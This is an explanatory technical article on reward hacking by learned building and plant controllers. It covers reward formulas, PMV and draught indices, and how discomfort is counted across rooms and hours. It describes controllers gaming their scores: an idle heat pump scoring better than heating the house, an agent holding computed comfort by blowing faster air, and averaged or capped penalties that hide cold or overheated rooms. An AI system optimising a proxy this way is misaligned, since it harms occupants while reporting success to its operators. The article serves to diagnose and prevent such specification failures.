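# Metric exploitation and sensor gaming by learned building and plant controllers

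## How learned controllers are trained, measured and scored

A learned controller runs heating, cooling or industrial plant using a rule produced by training rather than written by an engineer. Most buildings still use hand-written rules, either in a thermostat that switches at a set temperature or in a proportional-integral (PI) loop, which opens a valve further as the gap between the measured temperature and its setpoint grows or persists. An engineer tunes the loop when the building opens and may never adjust it again. A simple loop doesn't use weather forecasts, electricity prices or the hours when people are in, and heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) use so much energy that researchers have spent two decades looking for better controllers.

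Developers train a learned controller to raise a numerical score that stands in for what the owner and occupants want. Metric exploitation means raising the score without serving those wants, or while serving them worse, for instance by cutting the energy bill by leaving rooms too cold to work in. Sensor gaming is a special case in which the controller changes a sensor's reading more than it changes the quantity the sensor is meant to measure. Both result from a specification failure, which is a flaw in the score, the sensors or the simulator that lets some bad behaviour score higher than good behaviour.

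### One office zone

A single office zone is enough to show how the parts fit together. A fan pushes air over a coil of chilled water and into the room, a valve sets how much water flows through the coil, a temperature sensor hangs on the wall, and a dozen people work there during the day. Plant like this is ordinary. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, take as their reference an air handler at a Canadian college that serves six classrooms and an office area. Their simplest equation for the temperature T of such a zone is

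C · dT/dt = (O − T)/R + H + G + S

Here O is the outdoor temperature, R the resistance of the walls and windows to heat flow, and C the heat it takes to warm the zone by one degree. H is the heat the plant adds (negative when it cools), and is the only one of these quantities the controller can change. G is the heat from people and machines, and S is the heat from the sun.

Every few minutes the controller receives an observation: the sensor's reading, the time, and perhaps the outdoor temperature and a forecast. It then sets the valve and the fan according to its policy, the rule that maps observations to settings. After each step the training program computes a numerical reward and adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (Mason and Grijalva, 2019) gives the textbook form of that sum, which multiplies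 a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) sets γ to 0.98 for a hotel's chilled-water valves, with five-minute steps. A reward one hour away then counts for 78% of an immediate one, and a reward one day away for 0.3%, so tomorrow's discomfort has almost no effect on the sum.

This trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning (RL). It requires a great many episodes, which are runs of fixed length, such as one week of weather. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost*, trained each of their controllers on 1.2 million fifteen-minute steps, or about 34 years of building time. No owner would lend a building for that long, and early in training the policy operates the equipment more or less at random. Developers therefore train in a simulator, a program that computes how the room would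 respond. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found that every RL controller in their review of field trials had first been trained in a simulator. Developers often then install a frozen policy, which no longer changes.

In model predictive control (MPC), an optimiser uses a model of the room at every step to search for the best plan over the coming hours. It applies the plan's first setting, then searches again at the next step with fresh measurements. Liebeskind and colleagues used a planning horizon of 24 hours, or 96 steps. The model may be a hand-built equation like the one above or a surrogate, which is fitted to recorded data. MPC needs no trial and error, but it too maximises a score, so a badly chosen score can lead to bad settings in the same way.

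### From purpose to score

An office owner wants people to be able to work in comfort at a reasonable cost. No program can compute that, so developers substitute a metric calculated from sensor readings. Problems can arise in the choice of metric, in the sensor readings, and in the simulator that replaces both the room and the sensor during training.

The metrics used to score a controller leave things out. A common comfort metric measures how far the temperature strays outside a comfort band, and another is Predicted Mean Vote (PMV), a computed thermal sensation. A score based only on temperature and energy omits fresh air, so a policy could gain reward by slowing the fan on a mild day and leaving people in a stuffy room. Similarly, if the energy meter covers only the controlled zone, that zone can drift warm after hours while cooling in neighbouring zones removes part of its heat, using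 energy that the meter misses.

The sensor adds its own errors. It reports the temperature at one spot on one wall, with a delay, while the equation above uses a single temperature for the whole zone. If the sensor hangs in the stream of air from the duct, a short burst of cold air brings the reading into the band well before the desks cool down.

Simulator errors cause more trouble for a learned controller than for a PI loop, because training tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, including any that score well only because of the error. Most mismatches do less harm than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a policy trained on a digital copy of a house and then run unchanged in the real one. The policy kept most rooms in their comfort range and strayed slightly in a bathroom and dressing area. The paper identifies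 solar gains, which the copy reproduced poorly, as a main source of the differences between the copy and the house. This error did little harm, and nothing in the result suggests that the policy benefited from it.

### The usual reward

Most rewards in building control are a version of one formula:

reward = −energy − w × discomfort

In Liebeskind and colleagues' version, energy is the plant's consumption in the current step as a multiple of a reference rate (0.5 kWh per square metre per day), and discomfort is the number of degrees outside the comfort band. With w = 0.5, a room being two degrees too warm reduces the reward as much as running the plant at the reference rate. The designer has to choose w, which sets the trade-off between energy and comfort, because physics does not determine it.

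Real systems add terms to the reward. Ali and colleagues penalize their valve controller for discomfort and for energy use above a target, and penalize it less for moving the valve or holding it open. They deliberately gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because the controller could earn it by keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed. In *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Boitel and Zhang (2026) score their controller relative to a conventional loop with a fixed setpoint, which they run through the same simulated period at the start of each episode. Their reward therefore measures improvement over that loop and remains comparable between draughty and tight buildings.

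### What counts as metric exploitation

Outside building research the usual term is reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two functions form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ for which

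J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that the functions rank the two policies in opposite orders. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values the three rooms equally. A reward of one point for the attic and nothing for the rest is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. One point each for the attic and the bedroom is safe: no choice of rooms reverses the owner's order. Tampering with the sensors that feed the reward counts as a special case.

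The test is very hard to pass. Skalse and colleagues proved that when the policies compared include all those that act partly at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Any workable score for the office zone would therefore fail. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Hackability is a property of two reward functions and does not show whether a particular controller has exploited its score.

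*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, the kind of behaviour designers have in mind when they choose a score. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when cars drive normally. Automated cars trained on this proxy blocked an on-ramp, which let motorway traffic flow freely but left the cars behind them at a standstill. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000.

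Skalse and colleagues ask whether any two possible policies are ranked in opposite order by the proxy and the true reward, while Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether optimising the proxy lowered the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also require the proxy to correlate with the true reward at the outset. This excludes scores such as the negative of the true reward, which would do harm if optimised but would not ordinarily be called a proxy.

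The second approach is more practical for buildings, but without its correlation condition, because checking that would require a step-by-step record of the true reward, which building studies rarely have. Under the remaining test, a learned controller exploits its metric if it scores higher than a reference controller in the same building and weather but does worse on the quantity the score stands for. The reference is usually the PI loop or fixed setpoint already reported in the study. The test does not require deciding whether the controller is an agent.

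Liebeskind and colleagues' figures illustrate the test. Their simulated house in Brussels has a heat pump and no cooling, so its problem is the reverse of the office zone's. Over test periods of fourteen days, the PI loop used an average of 2.50 kWh per square metre and left 59 kelvin-hours of discomfort, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour. A heat pump that never starts uses no energy and leaves 2,390 kelvin-hours, equivalent to the house being seven degrees too cold around the clock. At the lowest weight they tried, w = 0.02, the penalties over the period sum to about 121 for the PI loop and 48 for the idle heat pump, so the idle heat pump scores much better even though the task was to keep the house within its comfort bounds.

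Three other things can look similar.

Poor training is the easiest cause to rule out, because a badly trained controller also scores poorly. At w = 2, runs of one learning algorithm that differed only in random seed averaged 13 kelvin-hours with a standard deviation of about 6, and that scatter comes from training. Training does not explain the idle heat pump, because MPC, with a good model of the house and exact forecasts, also left the heating off until w reached somewhere between 0.07 and 0.11. When an optimiser that never trained by trial and error settles on the same bad behaviour, the score is the more likely cause, though here the 24-hour horizon also limited how far ahead MPC could weigh energy against comfort.

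An unusual strategy may be a good one. A heat pump that runs before dawn in a house with loose night-time limits looks faulty, but MPC with a very heavy discomfort penalty used 8% less energy than the PI loop and left only 4 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Part of its advantage came from a forecast of when the tighter limits would begin. The PI loop had no forecast, and half of its discomfort fell in the two hours after a change of limits. The test also depends heavily on the reference, because a controller compared with a weak reference can provide much less comfort than it could have and still pass.

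Exploitation is hardest to distinguish from an honest trade-off between energy use and comfort. When w rose from 0.375 to 2, the learned controllers' energy use rose by 5 to 9% and discomfort fell by a factor of about seven. An owner could reasonably choose either end of that range. Calling either choice exploitation requires a limit on discomfort that was set independently of the score, and many studies never set one.

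### Grades of evidence and the share from real buildings

Building researchers seldom describe their own results as gaming, so each case needs a label for how well the evidence supports it:

- *Reported*: the authors themselves describe the behaviour as a failure.
- *Visible in the numbers*: the published figures meet the test above, but the authors do not describe them that way. The idle heat pump belongs here, since Liebeskind and colleagues present it as what happens at the low end of a range of weights.
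- *Possible by construction*: the formula, sensor or simulator would reward the behaviour, but nobody has shown a controller doing it. The slowed fan in the stuffy office is one of these.

Very little of the evidence under any label comes from real buildings. *Reinforcement learning for building controls* (Wang and Hong, 2020) reports that 11% of 77 RL studies were carried out in real buildings. *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality* (Otoo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8 of 130 studies, or 6%, had reached a building or a testbed. The true share is slightly lower, because one of the eight ran on BOPTEST, the simulation benchmark that also supplied the Brussels house. Khabbazi and colleagues searched for MPC as well as RL and found that field demonstrations made up 4% of 2,892 papers. The three reviews cover different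 literatures, so the falling percentages don't show a decline. Khabbazi and colleagues found 14 papers with RL in the field, 11 in commercial buildings and 3 in residential ones. One of the residential trials took place in a test room, and the other two lasted five days each.

A learned controller installed in a building does not always control it. The valve controller that Ali and colleagues built runs in shadow mode on 104 units, logging the settings it would have chosen while the existing system moves the valves. Ali and colleagues say that a comparison inside a simulator supports claims about the simulator, shadow running supports claims about the controller's advice, and only an active trial can show the effects on comfort and energy. A bad metric is easy to catch in a simulator because the true temperature of every simulated room is available, but tests in a simulator cannot reveal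 the simulator's own errors.

Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71% of the field demonstrations they reviewed used protocols that could make the results unreliable. In commercial buildings, trials that controlled only some of the rooms reported average energy savings of 27%, against 13% for trials that controlled the whole building. The reviewers suspect that the partial trials ignored heat flowing in from adjacent rooms, the same metering gap that would make the office zone's results look better than they are. Only 9% of the papers gave a confidence interval for their savings.

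## Comfort indices as training targets

A reward that counts degrees outside a comfort band gives two rooms at 25 °C the same score, even if one is still and humid and the other has a breeze. In 1970 the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger used climate-chamber experiments to build an index that accounts for such differences. His Predicted Mean Vote (PMV) estimates the average rating a large group would give for how warm they felt, on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). A simulator can compute PMV at every step without surveying occupants, which makes it a convenient training target.

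### Six inputs and a heat balance

Four of the inputs describe the room: air temperature, air speed, humidity, and mean radiant temperature, which is roughly the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces. The other two describe the people in it. Activity, which determines how much heat their bodies produce, is measured in met (1 met is 58 watts per square metre of skin, the output of someone sitting quietly). Clothing insulation is measured in clo and is about 0.5 for light summer clothes and 1.0 for indoor winter clothes.

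Fanger's calculation compares the heat a body produces with the heat it would lose in that room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels:

L = M − W − E − B − R − C

PMV = (0.303 e^(−0.036 M) + 0.028) × L

M is the heat from activity and W the part that goes into mechanical work, which is close to zero in an office. The body loses E by evaporation from the skin, B by breathing, R by radiation to the surroundings and C by convection to the air. At 1.2 met, typical of desk work, the factor in front of L is 0.053, so a surplus of 10 watts per square metre raises PMV by about half a point.

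A second formula converts PMV into the Predicted Percentage Dissatisfied (PPD), the share of people likely to feel too warm or too cool:

PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

PPD is lowest at a PMV of 0, where it is 5% because somebody in a large group is always dissatisfied. It rises to 10% at ±0.5 and 26% at ±1. The curve is nearly flat around zero, so a controller that lets PMV drift from 0 to 0.2 barely raises PPD.

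The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes both indices in ISO 7730. The fourth and current edition, *Ergonomics of the thermal environment*, replaced the 2005 edition in September 2025. ISO corrected mistakes in the standard's computer program, so developers who copied the older program into a reward function have a reason to check it. The standard covers draught in a separate clause from PMV because a person whose body is in thermal balance overall can still have a cold neck. Its comfort criteria assume mainly steady conditions, whereas a learned controller may change the fan setting every five minutes.

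### Faster air in place of colder air

Many combinations of inputs give the same PMV, so a controller trained on PMV and energy cost tends towards the cheapest combination it can reach. Air speed is one of the easier inputs to trade against the others. It affects PMV through the convection term, C = f × h × (clothing temperature − air temperature), where f allows for the extra surface area of clothing and h is the convective heat transfer coefficient. In moving air, h = 12.1 √v, where v is the air speed in metres per second.

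In summer, the office zone has people at 1.2 met and 0.5 clo, 50% relative humidity, and walls at the same temperature as the air. In nearly still air (0.1 m/s), PMV is zero at 24.7 °C. At 0.3 m/s, the convective heat transfer coefficient h rises from 3.8 to 6.6, and PMV is zero at 26 °C. If it is 32 °C outside, the warmer room takes in 18% less heat through its walls and windows. But fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so above some air speed the fan uses more extra energy than the cooling system saves.

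Yao, Huang and Teo (2025), in *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning*, describe an agent that learned to hold PMV by raising the air velocity instead of cooling the room as far. The agent sets the temperature and flow rate of the supply air, and an equation derives the air velocity from the flow. Its reward combines PMV with electricity cost through fuzzy logic, which grades conditions by degree instead of applying a sharp cut-off. On average, the agent achieved 6.16% higher savings in energy cost and 15.15% better thermal comfort than RL controllers that set only the supply temperature. Yao and colleagues see "superior intelligence" in its use of air velocity.

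The new agent had a control that its rivals lacked in the comparison, and some of the gain must come from that. An engineer could derive the same trade-off from the formula for h. The comfort figure is also based on PMV, which the agent was trained to improve, so it isn't an independent check on whether people would have been more comfortable.

Another difficulty is where the air speed is taken. Yao and colleagues calculate PMV from the temperature, flow and velocity of the supply air, but the heat balance needs the speed at the occupant's body, and a jet slows as it mixes with the room air. A reward that used the outlet speed directly would count cooling that never reaches the occupants, so the controller could leave the room too warm while its PMV stayed at zero.

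### The draught that PMV leaves out

Draught is unwanted local cooling of the body by moving air. The standard formula, which Roth, Heiselberg and Zhang, in *Thermal comfort and risk of draught with natural ventilation*, set out with its limits, predicts the percentage of people whom it will bother:

DR = (34 − t)(v − 0.05)^0.62 (0.37 v Tu + 3.14)

Here t is the local air temperature in °C, v is the mean air speed in m/s, and Tu is the turbulence intensity (the size of the speed fluctuations as a percentage of the mean). The formula holds from 20 to 26 °C and below 0.5 m/s, for people who are sitting still and feel neither warm nor cool overall.

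At 24 °C, 0.1 m/s and 40% turbulence, the three factors are 10, 0.156 and 4.62, which gives 7.2% dissatisfied. At 26 °C and 0.3 m/s they are 8, 0.423 and 7.58, which gives 25.7%. For the office zone, the two indices compare as follows:

| Air temperature | Air speed | PMV | PPD | Dissatisfied with draught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 0.1 m/s | −0.2 | 6% | 7% |
| 24.7 °C | 0.1 m/s | 0.0 | 5% | 7% |
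| 26 °C | 0.1 m/s | 0.4 | 8% | 6% |
| 26 °C | 0.3 m/s | 0.0 | 5% | 26% |

A controller that moved the zone from the first row to the last would slightly improve its PPD while more than tripling predicted complaints about draught. The definition of PPD therefore makes it possible to exploit the metric through air speed. Yao and colleagues' agent is also an example of metric exploitation, because neither of its two main reported gains is in a measure of draught.

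The 26% is uncertain. In *The impact of turbulence on draught*, Fanger, Melikow and Hanzawa exposed fifty seated people to six air speeds between 0.05 and 0.40 m/s, all at 23 °C, and found that turbulence significantly affected how they perceived draughts. *The significance of air velocity and turbulence intensity* describes a later test, also at 23 °C, which found that the formula weights air speed inaccurately. People reported more annoyance than it predicts at 0.3 m/s and below, and less at 0.4 m/s. The formula also describes draught at the neck, and it overestimates complaints about draught at the arms and feet.

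The natural defence of Yao and colleagues' agent is that people in warm rooms often welcome moving air, and that standards allow for this. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, added a limit on air speed at the ankles to the 2020 edition of its comfort standard:

v < 0.35 × PMV + 0.39

The air speed limit is 0.39 m/s when people feel neutral and 0.57 m/s at a PMV of +0.5, so air at 0.3 m/s would pass in the office zone. Roth and colleagues applied three methods to the same measurements from naturally ventilated rooms. They obtained a maximum draught rate of 45% with the standard formula, 37% after adjusting it for the feet, and 24% with a method that accounts for how warm the whole body feels. They conclude that the standard formula tends to overstate the draught risk in such rooms.

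The defence that people who feel warm may enjoy a breeze works less well for a controller that holds PMV at zero. PMV already includes the breeze's cooling effect, so the controller lets the room warm up until the two effects cancel. The occupants should then feel neutral overall, which is the condition Fanger's draught formula was made for.

Using faster air in place of colder air is legitimate when someone has checked the air where people sit. The PMV calculation should use the air speed at their bodies, and a separate limit should cover draught. The room should also be on the warm side of neutral, since the ankle limit falls to about 0.22 m/s at a PMV of −0.5. Roth and colleagues list the ability to adjust air speed among the factors that decide whether people find moving air pleasant or annoying, so a desk fan with its own switch is easier to defend than a ceiling outlet that only the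 controller can adjust.

A developer could add draught to the score. *Turbulence and draft* (1989), an article in ASHRAE's journal, noted that designers can estimate the risk of draught from computer predictions of air speed, turbulence and temperature. But a simulator with one temperature per room doesn't predict air speed at an occupant's neck. A fixed cap on airflow, set outside the reward, is simpler. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an air-handler controller that treats air quality this way. Its reward contains only temperature, and a separate rule overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million.

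### Inputs that designers fill in

Few buildings measure all six inputs. A wall sensor gives air temperature and perhaps humidity, and designers usually set the rest to constants. A constant can be worse than a noisy sensor, because its error always has the same sign and a controller can learn settings that score better because of it.

Clothing has a large effect on PMV. Suppose a winter reward assumes 1.0 clo, but the occupants of the office zone wear 0.5. At 1.2 met, in nearly still air at 50% humidity, the computed PMV is zero at 21.6 °C and PPD is at its minimum of 5%. For the occupants, the same room has a PMV of −0.9 and a PPD of 24%. Warming the room would lower the controller's reward, because it would raise the heating bill and worsen the computed comfort.

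Many rewards also set radiant temperature equal to air temperature, which ignores the effect of sunlit glass and cold windows. For someone in summer clothes in 24 °C air, surroundings 3 °C warmer than the air raise PMV from −0.2 to +0.2. A developer can also use the wrong measurement, for instance by computing PMV from the outdoor temperature.

In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a controller using a comfort index that treats air speed as constant, even though the controller changes air speed by setting the fans. Every five minutes, it sets the fan in each zone of a simulated seven-zone office in Hebei, China, to off, low, medium or high. The comfort term in its reward is PPD, averaged over the people present. To compute PPD, they fix air speed at 0.15 m/s, humidity at 40% and clothing at 0.63 clo. They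 also set radiant temperature equal to air temperature, which they justify by the building's good insulation. They vary the activity input, using separate heat outputs for sitting, standing and walking.

The controller used 138 kWh and left a mean PPD of 7.1%, against 157 kWh and 13.5% for MPC using the same learned model of the building. The reward doesn't penalize a strong draught or credit a welcome breeze, because the fan affects the index only through air temperature. The resulting error depends on the actual air speed. With the study's other assumptions, at 1.2 met and 25 °C, doubling the speed from 0.15 to 0.3 m/s lowers PMV from about +0.1 to −0.1. An error of that size wouldn't make a comfortable office unbearable, and nothing in the results suggests that the controller benefited from it. The reward's design allows exploitation, but leaves less room for it than Yao and colleagues'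 reward, because the controller can't lower the computed discomfort merely by speeding up the air.

Yang and colleagues also use PPD, computed from the same constants, to evaluate the trained controller. If the constants are wrong, the training target and the test are wrong in the same direction. Taking measurements in the room on a few sample days with a portable air-speed meter and a globe thermometer, which responds to radiant heat, would show how far the constants are from actual conditions.

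### How well PMV predicts votes

PMV predicts individuals' comfort poorly. Cheung and colleagues tested it in 2019 on the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, a large collection of field-study votes, and found that it matched a person's vote about one time in three. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) gives the figure as 33%. *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022), a review, also puts PMV's accuracy in real buildings at around 33% and advises against using PPD at all, which applies directly to rewards like Yang and colleagues'. *AutoTherm* (2022), which introduced a new comfort dataset, also found that PMV did not accurately predict its participants' ratings.

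Fanger designed PMV to predict the average vote of a group, so it can be wrong about most individuals while getting the average right. A hit rate of one in three may be tolerable for a dozen people in an open office, but it is a serious problem for one person in a private office.

Tests of PMV-based control with real occupants have produced more favourable results than the 33%. *Evaluation of Thermal Control Based on Spatial Thermal Comfort* (2025) compared three ways of combining individual PMVs into one figure for a group, and recorded how the participants actually felt. On average, no method brought the share of exactly neutral votes above 70%. When votes from −1 to +1 were counted as acceptable, the acceptable share exceeded 86.5% for all three methods and reached 98.4% for the best. In one scenario, however, two participants felt neutral while two others, with different personal factors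 such as clothing, felt slightly warm or warm.

The same study found that people tended to feel warmer than PMV predicted. This consistent bias matters more for metric exploitation than the low hit rate, because random errors largely cancel over a group and a controller can't gain much from them. A cooling controller saves money by letting the room drift towards the warm end of the allowed range. If people there feel warmer than PMV predicts, part of the savings comes from making them less comfortable than the index indicates. A bias the other way would have the same effect on a heating controller in winter.

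Some controllers hold PMV far more tightly than its accuracy justifies. *Energy optimization associated with thermal comfort and indoor air control* reports an agent that kept PMV between about −0.1 and +0.07 throughout its operating time while using 4 to 5% less energy than the existing system. PPD changes by only about 0.2 percentage points across that range. The agent also cut carbon dioxide by 10%, but its precise control of PMV is little evidence of what it achieved for occupants.

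### Rewards from votes and thermostats

Since the index is unreliable, several groups have tried to build the reward from what occupants report or do. The best-supported approach is a personal comfort model, fitted to one person's votes and sensor data. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* reports that such models substantially outperform PMV for individuals, but they need votes from each person over a long period. Cohort models are meant to reduce that effort by grouping similar people and asking a newcomer for as little as one vote. The replication found no support for the claim that this improves predictions. Comfort models can also fail to carry over between groups. *AutoTherm* found that a classifier trained on the ASHRAE database and tested on the study's own participants did worse than one trained on those participants and tested on the database.

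In *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026) used recorded votes and wearable sensor data from 14 people to train a model for each person that predicted whether they wanted the room cooler, warmer or unchanged. The controller earned reward in proportion to the predicted probability of "no change" after its action, with penalties for the size of the action, switching between actions and estimated energy use. The study had no room temperatures or HVAC data, so the actions changed a simulated stand-in for temperature.

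Ihianle and colleagues tested three learning methods. One of them, Q-learning, left the temperature unchanged in about 98% of its decisions. Its actions agreed with the recorded preferences 69% of the time, the highest rate of the three, because people mostly wanted no change. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was slightly below zero, so the controller had matched the most common answer without detecting who wanted a change. Ihianle and colleagues point this out, but they also describe the policy as stable and as intervening only when necessary.

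This doesn't meet the test for metric exploitation, because a simpler method that looked only one step ahead earned more reward and agreed slightly better than chance. But Q-learning scored best on raw accuracy and on predicted comfort per unit of intervention, both of which a controller can raise by doing very little.

The personal models are easier to exploit. For one participant, the chosen model was 89% accurate with a kappa of zero, and its other scores match those of a model that always gives the same answer. If that answer is "no change", as the balance of the votes suggests, the controller receives the comfort reward whatever the person feels. Checking each model for this before training would take little effort.

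Training on thermostat use avoids the need for questionnaires. In the master's thesis *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Thermal Comfort*, Korkusuz (2024) trained one policy on PMV and another on the thermostat adjustments of simulated people, who responded to discomfort partly at random. The first policy kept PMV within ±0.2 and the second within ±0.6. Korkusuz treats PMV as the ground truth, which favours the policy trained on it. The result shows that thermostat adjustments can carry enough information to learn from, at least when the people making them follow the same index used to judge the outcome.

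Real people are less consistent than simulated occupants, and a controller can exploit a reward that treats an untouched thermostat as a sign of comfort in several ways. Nobody touches the thermostat in an empty room. People also stop pressing buttons that seem to do nothing, so a policy that barely responds to requests could eventually receive as few complaints as one that keeps everyone comfortable. In a shared office, the reward may mostly reflect the comfort of the person who sits nearest the thermostat. Simulated occupants would expose these problems during training only if the designer programmed them to give up, leave or defer to a colleague.

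Occupants may also adapt in ways that raise the score. *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior* (2021) models a resident as a learner whose reward comes from PMV and who can continue an activity, leave it, or change the temperature or humidity. Someone doing housework produces more heat than someone resting on a sofa. If a controller kept the living room cold, computed comfort could therefore improve once the resident gave up resting and did housework instead. A controller could learn to do this wherever its reward uses measured activity, even without information about the resident's plans.

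## How discomfort is counted and priced

Many developers avoid PMV's uncertain inputs by scoring temperature alone. But even when the thermometer is accurate and well placed, a controller can exploit the rule that converts its readings into a score. That rule determines which rooms and hours count, how one large error compares with several small ones, and how much energy a degree of discomfort is worth.

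### From readings to kelvin-hours

For a comfort band with lower limit L and upper limit U, the violation at temperature T is

v = max(0, L − T, T − U)

and the total over n steps of Δt hours each, in kelvin-hours, is

C = Δt × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, prefer this total to the violation rate, the share of time spent outside the band. The rate counts shallow and deep excursions of the same duration equally.

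An office zone that is half a degree too cold for a whole ten-hour working day accumulates 5 kelvin-hours of discomfort, and so does one that is five degrees too cold for one hour and comfortable for the other nine. The violation rate is 100% on the first day and 10% on the second, so a controller trained on the rate would choose the hour of severe cold. A penalty on the squared temperature shortfall comes to 2.5 for the first day and 25 for the second, so a controller trained on that penalty would choose the day of mild cold. Most occupants would probably choose the same, but kelvin-hours are the more common measure.

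### One bad room

Scores for whole buildings usually add or average the violations of all the rooms. If one room in ten is five degrees too cold and the rest are comfortable, the average violation is half a degree, the same as if every room were half a degree too cold. A controller trained on that average tends to leave the discomfort where removing it takes the most energy, perhaps in a corner office with large windows. Averaging the temperatures before comparing them with the comfort band can hide a violation completely. Nine rooms at 22 °C and one at 16 °C average 21.4 °C, so for a band of 20 to 24 °C the violation is zero.

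Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained controllers for eight simulated zones modelled on houses at a Moroccan research site. Their reward adds up the zones' comfort violations, so it ranks policies as an average would. Compared with a rule-based controller, soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, cut annual energy use by 27.6% and reduced the share of time with any zone outside the comfort band from 46.6% to 37.8%. Yet under soft actor-critic, Zone 6 accumulated 10,713 kelvin-hours of violation, against a median of 4,513 across the zones. Zone 6 was outside the band for at most 37.8% of the year, or 3,311 hours, so its violation averaged more than 3 °C over the time it was outside.

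Ziadi and colleagues attribute this to crowding. Zone 6 has eight people in 16 square metres, and the policy did not account for how quickly they would warm it. That suggests incomplete training rather than exploitation, but the reward also penalised the failure only lightly. Zone 6 holds 23% of the occupants but supplies only one of the eight terms in the comfort penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another algorithm trained on the same reward, kept the median at 615 kelvin-hours but cut energy use by only 2.4%.

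One remedy is to weight each room by the number of people in it. The Smart Buildings Challenge, a 2026 machine-learning contest, does this in its score, which *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) uses for its experiments. This weighting would help the people in Zone 6, but someone alone in a private office would count for less. Shi and Jones instead give each room its own limit on kelvin-hours, so comfort in one room can't offset discomfort in another. In a simulated two-room flat in Milan, this approach used 19 to 21% less energy than the default controller and still reduced violations in both rooms.

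### Hours that do not count

Many designers set the discomfort penalty to zero when a building is empty, because comfort is not a priority then. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) gives this reason for the rule. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes the same rule in sbsim, a building simulator, where the comfort term is zero at any temperature during unoccupied periods.

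The rule works if the controller plans far enough ahead. Suppose the office zone cools to 16 °C on a winter night, people arrive at 08:00 expecting at least 21 °C, and the plant can warm the room by 2 °C an hour. Heating then has to start at 05:30. If the controller plans only one hour ahead, the penalty doesn't enter its calculation until 07:00, so the room is at 18 °C when people arrive and takes another hour and a half to reach 21 °C. The shortfall adds up to 2.25 kelvin-hours every morning. If heating starts only when people arrive, it is 6.25 kelvin-hours.

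Discounting has a similar but weaker effect in reinforcement learning. With the hotel controller's γ of 0.98 per five-minute step, a penalty two and a half hours away counts for 55% of an immediate one, which can make a late start look better than it is. Chen and colleagues' MPC plans only one five-minute step ahead, and a fixed rule outside the optimisation handles the morning warm-up.

The scheduled hours may also differ from the hours when people are in the building. Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *One Agent per Zone*, tested controllers in a simulated office with 15 conditioned zones and scored comfort only on weekdays from 07:00 to 19:59, which leaves out 103 of the week's 168 hours. They acknowledge that the simulated building is also occupied in the early morning, in the evening and on Saturdays. A controller could save energy by leaving people uncomfortable at those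 times without lowering its comfort score.

Kasnesis and colleagues added a partial remedy to the training reward for the reinforcement-learning controllers in the comparison. Discomfort between 05:00 and 07:00 has 40% of its daytime weight, which gives the controllers an incentive to prepare the rooms before people arrive.

### Penalties that stop growing

For each occupied zone and time step, Kasnesis and colleagues compute the comfort score

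1 − min(v, 1)²

where v is in degrees Celsius, and then average the results. A zone half a degree outside the band scores 0.75. A zone 1 °C outside scores 0, and so does a zone 5 °C outside. Once a zone is a full degree too warm, letting it get warmer costs nothing.

Averaging makes this worse. If two rooms are each 1 °C too warm, their mean score is 0. If all the cooling goes to one room, making it comfortable and leaving the other 5 °C too warm, the mean score rises to 0.5, even though total discomfort rises from 2 to 5 kelvin-hours per hour.

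The formula can be exploited, but there is no sign of exploitation in Kasnesis and colleagues' results. They used the score for evaluation, and their own controllers plan with a separate set of comfort preferences. A safety rule also takes over when a zone is more than 2 °C outside the band, which happened in about 4.4% of decisions. In their main test the controllers scored 0.912, so at most 8.8% of the scored readings were a degree or more outside the band. In a hot climate the score fell to 0.798, the lowest of any controller tested, which raises that limit to about 20%. The score doesn't distinguish a room that is one degree too warm from one that is four degrees too warm.

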